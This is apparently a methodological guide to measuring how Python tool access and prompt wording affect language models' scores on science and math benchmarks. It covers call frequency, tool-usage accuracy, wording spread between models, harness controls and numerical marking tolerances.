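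Accuracy therefore went up with the number of code runs, but the prompts changed other things too. The second prompt, for instance, kept the model from running corrected code after an error. For the verification prompt, Zhou and colleagues did test the request to verify separately from the use of code. When they asked the model to verify its answer in words instead of code, it scored 69.29%, slightly below the 69.69% it got with no request to verify, so the request evidently didn't help by itself.

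Checking in code also helped more in some subjects than in others. It added 8.4 points in number theory, where a short program can often test a candidate answer directly, 6.5 in intermediate algebra, and only 0.6 in geometry.

For the paper's headline score of 84.32%, the researchers sampled 16 solutions per problem and took a vote that gave more weight to solutions that had passed their own check. The weighting was sensible because answers that passed were right about 96% of the time. But a score from 16 attempts isn't comparable to a score from one, so most of the improvement from 73.54% to 84.32% can't be credited to the wording of the instruction.

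The model ran code more often on harder problems. An evaluator who uses logs to compare questions with and without Python calls may therefore find lower accuracy where the model used Python, even if Python helped on every one of those questions. Estimating the tool's effect requires running the same questions with and without access to Python.

This experiment used Python, so the mechanism applies to science questions better than results about web search do. The gains would probably differ in size, because the model tested is more than three years old, the problems were pure mathematics, and many current models check their work without a reminder.

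### What happens when the prompt discourages calls

Evaluators sometimes add a phrase such as "only if necessary" to save money or to stop a model from running code for trivial sums. Sun and colleagues tested this on 15 kinds of task, each at three levels of difficulty, by comparing several instructions with a default prompt that had no guidance on when to call a tool.

"Only if necessary" changed little. On average across the six models, it removed 0.06 calls per task and cost 1 point of accuracy. Telling the models that tools were expensive and that they should use them sparingly had a much larger effect:

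| Tasks | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy | Accuracy lost per call saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.55 | −6.3 points | 11.3 points |
| Medium | −0.47 | −7.9 points | 16.9 points |
| Hard | −0.35 | −11.1 points | 31.5 points |

The prompt removed more tool calls from easy tasks than from hard ones, so Sun and colleagues' description of the reduction as indiscriminate is a little too strong. But the prompt also removed many calls that the models needed, and losing each of those hurt performance substantially.

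The effect of the "sparingly" prompt varied widely between models. The three smaller Qwen3 models lost 16 to 19 points of accuracy. Qwen3-14B went from 2,211 calls to 1,020, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.3%. Qwen3-32B lost less than 1 point, and the two Llama models gained 1 or 2. This one phrase would shift the gap between Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B by about 17 points, so a prompt for measuring ability should not mention cost.

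Asking the model to think first about whether it needs a tool reduced needless calls in some Qwen models, but it broke tool use in the Llama models, which wrote that they were going to call a tool and then never produced a valid call. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. Someone who saw only the final scores might blame the tool or the model's reasoning for this drop, rather than the lack of valid calls.

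The models seemed to have information about which tasks were too hard for them. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations, recorded before the model began to answer, to predict whether it would fail without a tool. Given one task the model would fail and one it would solve, the classifier rated the first as the more likely failure 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. When told to use tools sparingly, the models evidently made poor use of this information.

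Only one of the 15 kinds of task let the model run Python. The others offered calculators, matrix functions, date tools, look-ups and similar tools. The hard look-up tasks concerned invented people and events, so the model could not have answered them by reasoning alone. A model can often answer a physics question without a tool by doing more work in text. The warning against discouraging tool calls should therefore also apply to Python, but discouraging them may well lower scores less on a science benchmark, especially for models that write long chains of thought.

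### One verb can switch calling on or off

The wording of a question can itself work as an instruction to use a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) took coding tasks and changed only the verb of the request, for instance from "write" to "discuss". Qwen3-8B began its reply with a tool call when given verbs like "write", and with ordinary text when given verbs like "discuss".

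The researchers built 500 such pairs for each of seven models, but kept only pairs in which changing the verb flipped the decision. The perfect contrast in their data therefore doesn't show how often a random change of verb would matter. The comparison with neutral requests on 200 held-out tasks is more informative. Qwen3-8B's average probability of starting with a call was 0.85 for a neutral request and 0.004 for one with an analysis verb such as "discuss".

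They also removed parts of the surrounding prompt to find the source of the tendency to call. Calls nearly disappeared when they removed the template that shows the format of a call. Their explanation is that the template creates a strong default towards calling, and words like "discuss" suppress it.

This evidence covers only how replies begin, and the researchers didn't mark any answers. Qwen3-8B ran with its reasoning mode off, so it had to commit to a type of reply at the first token. A model that reasons first can call Python partway through, when it reaches a step that needs a number. The tasks were also programming tasks, where users who say "write" want code and users who say "discuss" want prose, so the difference in responses is partly what they wanted. Physics questions usually use "find", "calculate" or "determine", which may not differ as sharply.

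A benchmark may contain both "Calculate the force on the block" and "Explain how large the force on the block is". An explicit instruction about when to use Python makes it less likely that the verb determines whether the model runs code.

### Whether a model knows that it needs help

Letting a model choose when to use a tool works well only if the model can tell which questions it would get wrong without it. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Call or Not to Call* by running seven models with no tool, with a compulsory tool and with a free choice. They counted a model as needing the tool on a question if its unaided answer wasn't good enough, and defined the benefit as how much the tool improved its answer. They compared need and benefit with the models' reports of needing help and with the calls the models made.

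When GPT-5.5 had to describe people, places and other entities from real chat logs, it sometimes searched the web after reporting that it needed no help. Its factuality score was 0.85 without search, 0.86 with compulsory search and 0.85 when it chose for itself. Picking the better of the answers with and without search for each question would have given 0.94, so search helped on some questions and hurt on others, and GPT-5.5 didn't choose well when to use it. Mistral Small 3.1 never searched when it had the choice and scored 0.70, compared with 0.83 when search was compulsory.

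The calculator tests are closer to the present subject than the search tests, because search, unlike Python, can mislead a model with irrelevant or wrong pages. One calculator test used GSM-Hard, the version of GSM8K with large numbers that Gao and colleagues made for PAL. Llama-3.2-3B chose the calculator on 97% of these problems and got 2% right. When the researchers kept only its first calls, up to a limit of 20% of the problems, and used its unaided answers for the rest, it got 14% right. The model evidently needed help but couldn't use the calculator properly.

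Stronger models lost much less through poor choices about when to use a tool. On the same problems, gpt-oss-120b called the calculator 31% of the time and scored 65%. When a classifier used the model's internal activations to predict when it needed the calculator, and decided the calls on that basis, the model scored 67% with slightly fewer calls. The same approach lowered Mistral's score from 51% to 43%. The classifier predicted whether Mistral needed the calculator, not whether using it would help, and it sent many more problems to a calculator that Mistral used badly.

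Wu and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model. A higher limit would probably raise unaided scores, so fewer questions would count as needing a tool. They also didn't test Python, which is harder for a model to use than a calculator but can do much more in one call. An evaluator can still use their three-way design on physics questions, changing only the tool.

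### Measuring whether calls fall where the model needs them

Lyu and colleagues propose a simple score for the choices a model makes under permission. They first run every question without tools. Questions the model gets right are "easy" for that model, and the others are "hard". They then permit the tool and record where the model calls it:

tool-usage accuracy = ½ × (easy questions answered without the tool / all easy questions + hard questions answered with the tool / all hard questions)

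Here "answered with the tool" means only that the model called it, whether or not the final answer was right. Suppose a model gets 120 of 200 questions right without Python. When it may use Python, it makes these choices:

| | Called Python | Didn't call Python | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for this model | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Hard for this model | 48 | 32 | 80 |

Its tool-usage accuracy is ½ × (90/120 + 48/80) = ½ × (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.675, or 67.5%. A model that always calls Python scores ½ × (0 + 1) = 50%, as does one that never calls it. A model that calls Python at random on a share p of the questions has an expected score of ½ × ((1 − p) + p), which is 50% for any p. Averaging the two fractions also prevents the larger group from dominating. If the score were the share of right choices across all 200 questions, a model that never called Python would get 120/200, or 60%, without assessing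 whether any question needed it.

The two fractions should appear next to the average because they indicate different problems. On SciBench, where the tool was Python, Lyu and colleagues found that GPT-4o called it on every question and so averaged exactly 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 54% for nearly the opposite reason, answering 73% of its easy questions directly but calling Python on only 36% of its hard ones. Both models date from 2024, so these figures are of historical interest.

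Which questions count as "easy" depends on the model. In the example about the charged block, a model reasoning in text wrote the right formula, then left out the charge, made a mistake with the square root and answered 3,060,000. The question counts as hard for that model, although it would be trivial for most current models.

This can make comparisons between models misleading. Suppose a second model calls Python on the same 78 questions as the first, but is better at written arithmetic. Without Python, it gets the same 120 questions right, plus 40 of the 48 hard ones on which both models call Python. For this model, 160 questions count as easy, and it answers 90 of them directly. The other 40 count as hard, and it calls Python on 8 of them. Its tool-usage accuracy is ½ × (90/160 + 8/40), or about 38%. That is almost 30 points lower than the first model's score, even though the second model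 made the same calls and gets more questions right without Python.

Labelling a question easy or hard from a single attempt without Python is also unreliable, because a question that the model solves half the time gets its label by luck. This usually pulls the measure towards 50%. Making several such attempts at each question and setting a threshold, such as three correct out of four, reduces the problem.

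Tool-usage accuracy also doesn't measure whether a call helped. If a model chooses the wrong physical law, the question counts as hard and calling Python counts as the right choice, even though Python can't correct the law. Needless calls may also do no harm to accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B got 20.8% of the SciBench test questions right without tools, 29.2% when it was allowed to use them and 31.7% when it had to. The last difference is only 3 questions out of 120, but it gives no reason to prefer the model's own choices. Tool-usage accuracy is useful for finding out why a model scores low when tools are optional, but it shouldn't replace that score.

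### Writing and piloting the instruction

An evaluator should choose the wording of the instruction before the test, using questions that won't count towards the result. Trying several wordings on the test itself and keeping the best would inflate the score. A pilot of sixty to a hundred questions from the same source is usually enough, provided some need only a line of algebra and others need iteration or numerical integration.

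1. **Decide what the score is for.** Someone who wants to know what the model can do should start with encouragement. Someone predicting its behaviour in a product should start with permission, in the product's own words. Either way, a text-only run is necessary for calculating the tool gain.

2. **Write the two prompts together.** They should differ only in what they say about Python. A prompt that encourages its use might read:

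```
You can run Python with the python tool. It has NumPy, SciPy and SymPy.
Variables persist between calls, and each call can take up to 60 seconds.
Use Python for the numerical steps, and print the values you need.
End with a line that starts "Final answer:" and gives the number in SI units.
```

The text-only version keeps the last line and replaces the others:

```
Work out the answer in writing. You can't run code in this test.
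End with a line that starts "Final answer:" and gives the number in SI units.
```

3. **Run the pilot with Python absent, permitted, encouraged and required.** For each model and condition, record accuracy, call frequency, the number of calls per question, and how many questions ended with a malformed call or an exhausted budget. If the "required" run has a call frequency well below 100%, the harness needs to send direct answers back with a reminder.

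4. **Read the failures.** The most useful ones are questions that the model got wrong without a call under permission but right when it had to use Python. Many such cases mean that permission understates what the model can do. The opposite pattern, in which a required call turns right answers into wrong ones, suggests faulty code, a missing library or a budget that is too small.

5. **Revise for behaviour, not for small gains in accuracy.** With 60 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 6 points, so a wording that scores 3 points higher has shown nothing. A rise in call frequency from 40% to 95% is far too large to be chance. If encouragement leaves one model at 40%, a more direct sentence may help, such as "Run Python for every calculation with more than one step".

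6. **Treat the models alike.** One wording for all of them is easiest to explain, but it can produce very different call frequencies, as the "sparingly" prompt did. An evaluator who wants each model's best performance can tune the wording separately, if every model gets the same number of revisions on the same pilot questions. For a comparison between models, a required-use run is a good addition, because it removes most of the difference in call frequency.

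7. **Fix the wording and run the test once.** Then compare call frequency in the test with the pilot. A large change, say from 90% to 50%, means that the test questions differ from the pilot questions or that something in the harness has changed. It is worth finding out which before looking at the accuracy.

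## Checking whether the result depends on the wording

Fixing the instruction before the test stops an evaluator from picking the wording with the best score, but an equally sensible wording might still have ranked the models differently. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, found that such ranking changes can easily happen when models have tools, even if the wordings never mention the tools.

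One question asks how many atoms other than hydrogen are in the molecule C=CC1=C(C=CC(=C1)Br)Br. The answer is 10 (eight carbon and two bromine). Qwen3-8B had a tool that counts such atoms. Under four wordings of the prompt, it called the tool and answered correctly. Under a fifth, which gives the molecule before the question, it counted in prose, ran out of tokens without calling the tool, and got the answer wrong. When the researchers included the tool's result in the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five wordings.

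### Separating the call from everything around it

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on five kinds of question. Questions about molecules, graphs (small networks of connected nodes) and music in text notation have four answer options, while those about financial tables and competition mathematics have numerical answers.

Each kind of question has five wordings. One wording for the molecule questions ends with "Reply with a single letter", and another ends with "Respond with only the option letter". The description of the tools comes before the wording and stays the same.

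The tools are ready-made functions rather than free-form Python. For molecules and graphs, a single function usually returns the answer. For tables and mathematics, the model gets look-ups, a calculator or an equation solver, and has to combine the results itself.

Adding a tool loop changes several things at once, so the researchers ran the same questions under several conditions:

| Condition | What the model gets | What it helps to isolate |
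|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | The question and a line for the answer | Performance with no written working |
| Reasoning without tools | Room to write before the answer line | The effect of written working |
| Working tools | A tool description and a plain-text loop that runs calls | The effect of tools and loop together |
| Empty tools | The same loop, but every tool returns "no information" | The effect of the loop without useful results |
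| Supplied report | The tool's result in the prompt, with no loop | Whether the ranking is stable when no call is necessary |
| Forced call | Working tools, but the harness refuses the first answer that comes without a call | Whether missed calls cause the instability |
| Native calling | The same tools in the model's own structured format | Whether the plain-text interface causes it |

For molecules, the six models scored 46% to 57% by reasoning, 75% to 100% with working tools, and 33% to 51% with empty tools. The gain therefore came from the tools' results rather than from a prompt that encouraged the models to work more carefully. The empty-tool condition is an imperfect control, though, because a model that gets nothing useful from its tools may keep calling them.

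### How far the gap between two models moves

Suppose model A scores 95% under one wording and 77% under another, while model B scores 90% under both. A leads by 5 points under one wording and trails by 13 under the other, so the gap moves by 18 points. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski call this range the wording spread of the pair:

D(w) = accuracy of A under wording w − accuracy of B under wording w

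wording spread = largest D(w) − smallest D(w)

The wording spread describes a comparison, not a single model. If a wording costs both models 10 points, their spread is zero.

The researchers had predicted that tools would halve the spread of every pair. In molecules, the plain-text loop instead widened the spread in 37 of 60 comparisons and narrowed it in 2, relative to reasoning without tools. The 60 comparisons cover the 15 pairs formed by the six models, with each molecule written in four notations. The median spread was 17 points with the loop and 2 points when the prompt supplied the tool's result.

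Spreads widened less often in the other subjects, in 12 of 45 comparisons for graphs, 17 of 45 for music, 15 of 45 for tables and 5 of 15 for mathematics. These comparisons share models and questions, so they are far from independent, and one unstable model can make many of them look unstable. Every comparison with a wider spread included Llama-3.1-8B in graphs and Qwen3-30B-A3B in mathematics.

The researchers counted a ranking as reversed only if one model led by more than 5 points under one wording and trailed by more than 5 under another. With tools, this happened for 4 of the 15 pairs of models in molecules, 4 in music and 2 in mathematics. It never happened when the models reasoned without tools.

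The wording matters less to someone who only wants to pick a good model. The researchers chose the best model under one wording and scored it under the other four. On average, this lowered accuracy by 3 points in music and by less than 1 point elsewhere.

### From call frequency to accuracy

A model's accuracy with tools depends on how often it calls them. Let c be its call frequency, a₁ its accuracy on questions where it makes at least one call, and a₀ its accuracy on the rest. Then

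accuracy = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀)

This is true by definition, because accuracy is the average of a₁ and a₀, weighted by how many questions fall into each group.

Suppose a model's accuracy is a₁ = 0.98 when it calls the tool and a₀ = 0.45 when it doesn't. If it calls the tool on 95% of questions, its overall accuracy is 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.53, or about 0.95. If another wording lowers its call frequency to 60% and leaves a₁ and a₀ unchanged, its overall accuracy drops to 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.53, or about 0.77. A second model that scores 0.90 under both wordings would rank below the first model under the original wording and well above it under the other. The ranking changes when the first model's call frequency falls below about 85%.

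The molecule results come close to this simple case. When a model called a tool, it was right 97% to 100% of the time under every wording, so its score depended mostly on how often it called one.

The accuracy a₁ comes from questions where the model called Python and a₀ from questions where it didn't, so a₁ − a₀ doesn't measure the benefit of a call. Suppose a test has 60 hard questions and 40 easy ones. Without Python, a model gets 20 of the hard questions and 38 of the easy ones right. With Python, it would get 48 and 39. If it calls Python only on the hard questions, a₁ is 48/60, or 80%, and a₀ is 38/40, or 95%. The difference is −15 points, although the model got 28 more questions right by using Python. If a model calls Python mainly on easy questions, the difference would make Python look more useful than it is.

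For the same reason, the formula can't be used to predict what happens when a model makes fewer calls without an assumption about the questions that lose them. If the model stops calling Python only on questions it didn't need Python for, a₀ rises and the score may not fall.

The formula can still describe where a change in accuracy came from. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compare each wording with the average over all five, marked here with a prime, and attribute this much of the change to call frequency:

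½ (c − c′) × [(a₁ − a₀) + (a₁′ − a₀′)]

Suppose the averages are the values above (c′ = 0.95, a₁′ = 0.98 and a₀′ = 0.45), and one wording gives c = 0.60, a₁ = 0.98 and a₀ = 0.55. Accuracy is then about 14.5 points lower than average. The drop in calls lowers it by 16.8 points, and the better accuracy on questions without a call raises it by about 2.3.

The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the gaps between models was associated with this call-frequency part. It was 94% in molecules, 75% in graphs and 57% in music, but only 6% in tables and 7% in mathematics. Most of the variation came from whether the model made the call when a single call returned the answer, but from other sources when the model had to combine several results.

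### What made the calls steadier

The researchers changed the molecule test in several ways. They recorded the range of each model's call frequency across the five wordings, and how many of the 12 comparisons among three models had a wider spread than with immediate answers.

| Change to the test | Range for Qwen3-8B | Range for Phi-4 | Range for Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons with a wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
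| None (plain-text loop) | 43 points | 27 | 22 | 10 of 12 |
| Four times the token budget | 41 | 25 | not run | 4 of 4 |
| 10% of tool results wrong | 43 | 22 | 23 | 8 of 12 |
| 30% of tool results wrong | 42 | 27 | 23 | 6 of 12 |
| 50% of tool results wrong | 42 | 25 | 23 | 0 of 12 |
| Same closing sentence in every wording | 35 | 21 | 8 | 7 of 12 |
| First rewrite of the tool description | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 of 12 |
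| Second rewrite of the tool description | 34 | 30 | 11 | 9 of 12 |
| First answer without a call refused | 1 | 14 | 21 | 1 of 12 |

The researchers tested native calling on a slightly different group, with Mistral-Small-24B in place of Phi-4. All three models then called a tool on every molecule question under every wording. The number of comparisons with a wider spread than with immediate answers fell from 10 of 12 to none. With supplied reports, none of the 60 comparisons across all six models had a wider spread either.

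With the larger token budget, almost no answers were cut off, but how often the models called Python varied as much as before. Running out of tokens therefore doesn't explain most of the missed calls, although it did end the atom-counting attempt described earlier.

The runs with wrong results are a good check on the explanation. The models called the tools as unevenly as before, but the gap between models widened less as the results got worse. When half of the results are wrong, a call helps little, so how often a model makes one hardly matters.

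Rejecting answers given without a Python call worked fully only for Qwen3-8B. The other two models often answered again without a call, and the harness accepted the second answer. A harness that kept rejecting such answers, up to some limit, would test the explanation more thoroughly.

The two rewrites of the tool description had very different effects, although the tools were the same. Moving the description into the system message raised Qwen3-8B's call frequency to 100% under every molecule wording, but widened Llama-3.1-8B's range across those wordings from 22 to 52 points.

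A request for a short answer can reduce tool calls, and this influence is the easiest to overlook. In the multiple-choice subjects, the wording that ends with "Respond with only the option letter" reduced calls the most. The effect was extreme for Qwen2.5-72B, an older model tested separately, which called a tool on at most 3% of molecule and graph questions under that wording and on at least 61% under each of the others. When all the wordings had the same closing sentence, it called a tool every time. The instruction plausibly discourages tool calls because a call is itself a reply that contains more than a letter.

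But that sentence can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-72B still called tools under another wording that ends with a nearly identical request, "Output just the letter of the best candidate". The effect seems to depend on the rest of the prompt as well. The wordings that encouraged calls also differed across the six main models, so there is no single phrase to remove.

### When the tools return only part of the answer

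The tests on tables and mathematics are closer to ordinary scientific work, because a model has to decide what to compute and then use the result. Here the tool loop often made scores worse. The table shows average accuracy over the five wordings, in per cent:

| Model | Tables: reasoning | Tables: working tools | Tables: empty tools | Maths: reasoning | Maths: working tools | Maths: empty tools |
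|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73 | 62 | 54 | 82 | 82 | 79 |
| Phi-4 | 75 | 57 | 53 | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 | 22 | 19 | 56 | 30 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71 | 61 | 29 | 85 | 86 | 84 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 74 | 46 | 45 | 77 | 68 | 65 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74 | 70 | 68 | 80 | 64 | 65 |

With working tools, all six models scored lower on tables than they did by reasoning alone, and four scored lower on mathematics. With empty tools, scores were mostly only a few points lower still. The loop itself therefore caused most of the drop, and correct results from the tools didn't make up for it.

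Part of the trouble was that some models kept calling tools until they ran out of calls. With empty tools, four models used all six allowed calls on 17% to 68% of the table questions. When the tools worked, native calling helped some models. It cut the share of table questions on which Llama-3.1-8B used all its calls from 61% to 8%, and it raised Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy on tables from 46% to 63%, which is still below the 74% that model reached by reasoning.

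Native calling didn't make these tests stable either. Across wordings, Mistral-Small-24B's call frequency ranged from 28% to 90% on tables, and Qwen3-8B's ranged from 24% to 84% in mathematics. An evaluator who finds a negative tool gain should therefore check whether the loop caused it before concluding that computation doesn't help the model. A run with empty tools is an easy way to check.

### Whether the marking creates the instability

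A score can also depend on the wording because the marking program fails to recognise some correct answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier work. They tested seven models without tools on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They compared the usual automatic marking with marking by a language model, which judged whether each answer matched the reference.

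On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual method, which compares the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation was 28 points with this method and 0.5 points with the judge. Hua and colleagues also measured how similar the models' rankings were across templates, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. For the four open models, agreement rose from 0.30 with the usual method to 0.92 with the judge.

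A good marking program can do as well as a judge. On MATH, where the program simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, agreement was 0.96 with either method. This is encouraging for numerical science questions, because a program can mark them by comparing numbers and units.

The case is weaker for harder science questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, the judge raised agreement on the order of the four open models from 0.15 to only 0.50. Agreement reached 0.90 when the researchers added three stronger commercial models, but an order is easier to reproduce when the models differ more in ability. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of these questions and found that for 48% of them, whether the answer was right depended on the template.

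Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that stronger models can be sensitive to wording too. For each model, they took the paraphrase that lowered its score most on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks. The average loss was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Both models are more than a year old and were tested without tools.

One small change to the prompt, such as a typo or extra quotation marks, altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Swapping two nearly tied models counts as a change, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds. Written reasoning helped only a little. With it, Claude Opus 4.5's average loss due to typos, missing words and extra spaces fell from 2.8 points to 2.4.

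When a language model judges the answers, the result can also depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges five equivalent versions of their instructions and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With identical instructions, repeated runs agreed at 0.89. When the wording changed, agreement on the correctness of answers averaged 0.47 across five judges, although gpt-oss-120b reached 0.85. These judges gave marks from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no match with a reference. Combining verdicts from several versions of the instructions made the results more reliable, but for a numerical answer it is simpler not to use a judge.

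Hua and colleagues' explanation does account for one result from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who first scored the graph test by taking the option letter with the highest probability as the model's first token. When they instead read the letter from an answer line, the median spread fell from 25 points to 5. But even with the answer line, the spreads were still wider with tools. If a model skips a tool call and miscounts the atoms, its answer is wrong, and better marking can't fix it. An evaluator should therefore fix the answer extraction first and then look at the tool calls.

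### What remains unknown about frontier models that write code

Across the original and follow-up tests, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Within the Qwen3 family, models with 14 billion parameters or more called tools on nearly every question under nearly every wording, while the 4- and 8-billion models' tool use often varied with the wording. This suggests the problem fades as models improve, but size alone doesn't solve it, since Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in the study and from an earlier generation, varied the most.

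Current frontier models usually reason at length, while Qwen3-8B ran with its thinking mode off. When the researchers switched thinking on, the share of molecule questions on which the model called a tool dropped from 84% to 12%. They allowed only 2,048 tokens of thinking, which cut off much of it, so the result is weak evidence about a model with a normal budget. Still, call frequencies measured without thinking may not hold when thinking is on.

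A frontier model may not call a tool every time either. In the web-search test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 searched the web on 32% of the questions when it had the choice. That leaves plenty of room for a different wording of the choice to raise or lower the rate, but the test used only one wording, so it doesn't show whether the rate would change.

How often a model calls Python should matter less if it calculates well in text. If a₁ is 0.98 and a₀ is 0.90, a drop in call frequency from 95% to 60% lowers accuracy by about 3 points, compared with 19 points when a₀ is 0.45. On questions that require thousands of numerical steps, a₀ could be low even for a very strong model.

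A model that writes its own Python can also vary its approach much more than one that calls a function returning the answer. It may run a quick estimate under one wording and a full simulation with a final check under another, and both count as a call. In this respect, Python is more like the calculator in the mathematics test, where call frequency explained little of the instability. A steady call frequency is therefore weaker evidence that the comparison is stable when models write their own programs.

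In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how to adapt the controls to such models. They studied DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two small models that write Python while answering questions about images, charts and mathematics. In one condition, they kept the program in the transcript but replaced its output with a blank. In another, they deleted the program and kept the output. The model then gave its final answer from the edited transcript.

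DeepEyesV2 got the same result, right or wrong, as in the full run on 83% of the reasoning questions when it kept only the program, 78% when it kept only the output, and 77% with tools forbidden. Perhaps writing the program helped it organise the problem, whatever the output was.

About 93% of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96% of those that Thyme did, were also solvable without them. But Guo and colleagues counted a question as solvable without tools if either the same model without tools or a separately trained text-only model got it right, which makes the overlap larger than it would be with only one of those models. Many of the questions also required looking at a picture rather than calculating, so the result doesn't imply that Python would add equally little in physics.

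None of these experiments measures how a frontier model's use of Python varies across neutral wordings of a science question. Anyone who needs to know this for a particular comparison has to test it.

### Running the test on a science benchmark

A useful version of the test needs about 150 questions and five wordings. The wordings should sound like things that different evaluators might reasonably write:

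```
1. {question}
2. Solve the problem below.
   {question}
3. Here is a problem from a science course: {question}
   What is the value it asks for?
4. Question: {question}
   The answer is a single number.
5. {question}
   I only need the value.
```

Every prompt gives the same Python instruction in the same place and ends with the same "Final answer:" line, so the marking program has an equal chance of finding the answer under each wording. The fifth wording is included because a request for a short answer had a large effect on some models. The spread is worth calculating both with and without it.

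Each model answers every question under every wording, once with Python and once without. With two models, five wordings and 150 questions, that makes 2 × 5 × 2 × 150 = 3,000 answers. The log should record accuracy, how often each model called Python, on which questions it did so, and how often a budget ran out.

Most models choose their tokens partly at random, so the gap between two models will vary between runs even when the wording stays the same. If the gap has a random error of 3 points in each run, its range over five runs will average about 7 points by chance alone. The evaluator can estimate this range for the actual models by running one wording with Python five times, which takes four extra runs and adds 1,200 answers. If those repeats produce a range of 7 points, a range of 8 points across five wordings is little evidence that the wording matters. Paired statistics, which compare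 results question by question, can make this judgement more precise.

The number of wordings also affects the spread. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested three models with ten wordings instead of five, the typical spread in molecules almost tripled with tools but grew by only 12% with immediate answers. Published spreads are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of wordings, preferably the same ones.

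If the spread is clearly wider with Python than without it, the evaluator should next check how often each model calls Python. When one model's call frequency changes by 20 points or more, the evaluator should repeat the test with a requirement to run Python, or with native calling if the first test used plain text. If the spread then shrinks to that seen in the repeated runs, uneven calling probably caused most of it.

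If the call frequency is steady, the evaluator should check whether the same questions get calls under each wording. On graphs, Mistral-Small-24B's call frequency ranged by only 6 points across wordings, but on 38% of the items it called a tool under some wordings and not under others. These changes mostly cancelled out in the average. If the same questions get calls, the evaluator should read the programs and look for different methods, missing checks and exhausted budgets.

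A supplied-report run takes more work with free Python, because there is no ready-made result to put in the prompt. For about 30 questions, the evaluator can write a reference program and paste its output below each wording of the question. If both models answer correctly every time, they can reliably read and report a result, and the instability comes from getting that result. This run doesn't test whether the models can set up the problem, because the reference program does that for them.

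If the order of two models still changes between wordings after these checks, the evaluator shouldn't use a single wording to decide the winner. Each model's average score over all the wordings is a better estimate, but a 2-point lead in that average doesn't justify ranking one model above the other when the gap between them ranges from +6 to −9 points across wordings.

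## Marking the answers and calculating the gain

A tool gain is a model's score with Python minus its score without it, so it depends on which answers the marking program accepts. The same marking rule can affect the two scores differently, because a model that has run Python tends to give more digits than one that has worked in text, and often uses a different unit or notation.

### How close an answer has to be

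Most marking programs for numerical questions use a relative tolerance. An answer a counts as right if

|a − r| ≤ t × |r|

where r is the reference answer and t the tolerance. For SciBench, Wang and colleagues set t to 5%. An absolute tolerance allows a fixed distance instead, |a − r| ≤ d, whatever the size of r.

A loose tolerance can hide a gain from better arithmetic. Suppose a model sets up 150 of 200 questions correctly, and Python computes all 150 exactly. When the model does the arithmetic in text instead, 120 of those answers are within 1% of the correct value, 20 are 1% to 5% off, and 10 are further off. With a 5% tolerance, 140 of the text answers count as right, so the gain from Python is 10 questions, or 5 percentage points. With a 1% tolerance, only 120 count as right, so the gain is 30 questions, or 15 percentage points.

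Answers based on the wrong physics can also fall within 5% of the reference answer. In one SciBench question, the model must use the van der Waals equation to find the pressure of 92.4 kg of nitrogen in 1 m³ at 500 K. This equation corrects the ideal gas law for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. The reference answer is 140 atm. The ideal gas law gives 135.3 atm, which is 3.4% lower, so a model that ignores the correction still passes.

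A very tight tolerance can instead reject correct answers, because textbooks round theirs. Another SciBench question is how close Halley's comet comes to the Sun, given an eccentricity of 0.967 and a period of 76 years. Kepler's third law gives a semi-major axis of 76^(2/3), or 17.94, times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Multiplying by 1 − 0.967 gives 0.592 of that distance, or 8.86 × 10¹⁰ m. The textbook's answer is 8.8 × 10¹⁰ m, so a tolerance of 0.5% would reject the correct calculation.

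A rule that compares significant figures does even worse here. The result calculated without early rounding becomes 8.9 and fails. A model that works in text and rounds 0.592 to 0.59 before converting to metres gets 8.83 × 10¹⁰ m, which rounds to 8.8 and passes. Switching that model to Python would therefore appear to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

An evaluator can avoid most of this by recomputing the references to four or more digits and using a tolerance of about 1%. It also helps to save every raw answer and mark the whole set again at 0.1% and 5%. If the gain changes a lot, the evaluator can check the answers that switched between correct and incorrect to see whether arithmetic or rounding is responsible.

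Some quantities need an absolute tolerance. When the reference answer is zero, a relative tolerance accepts only an exact zero. A model working in text writes "0", but a program may print 1.2e-16, Python's result for the sine of π. A 5% tolerance on a pH of 7 allows an error of 0.35, or a factor of 2.2 in hydrogen ion concentration. The same tolerance allows an error of about 15 degrees on a temperature of 298 K, but only 1.25 degrees if that temperature is written as 25 °C.

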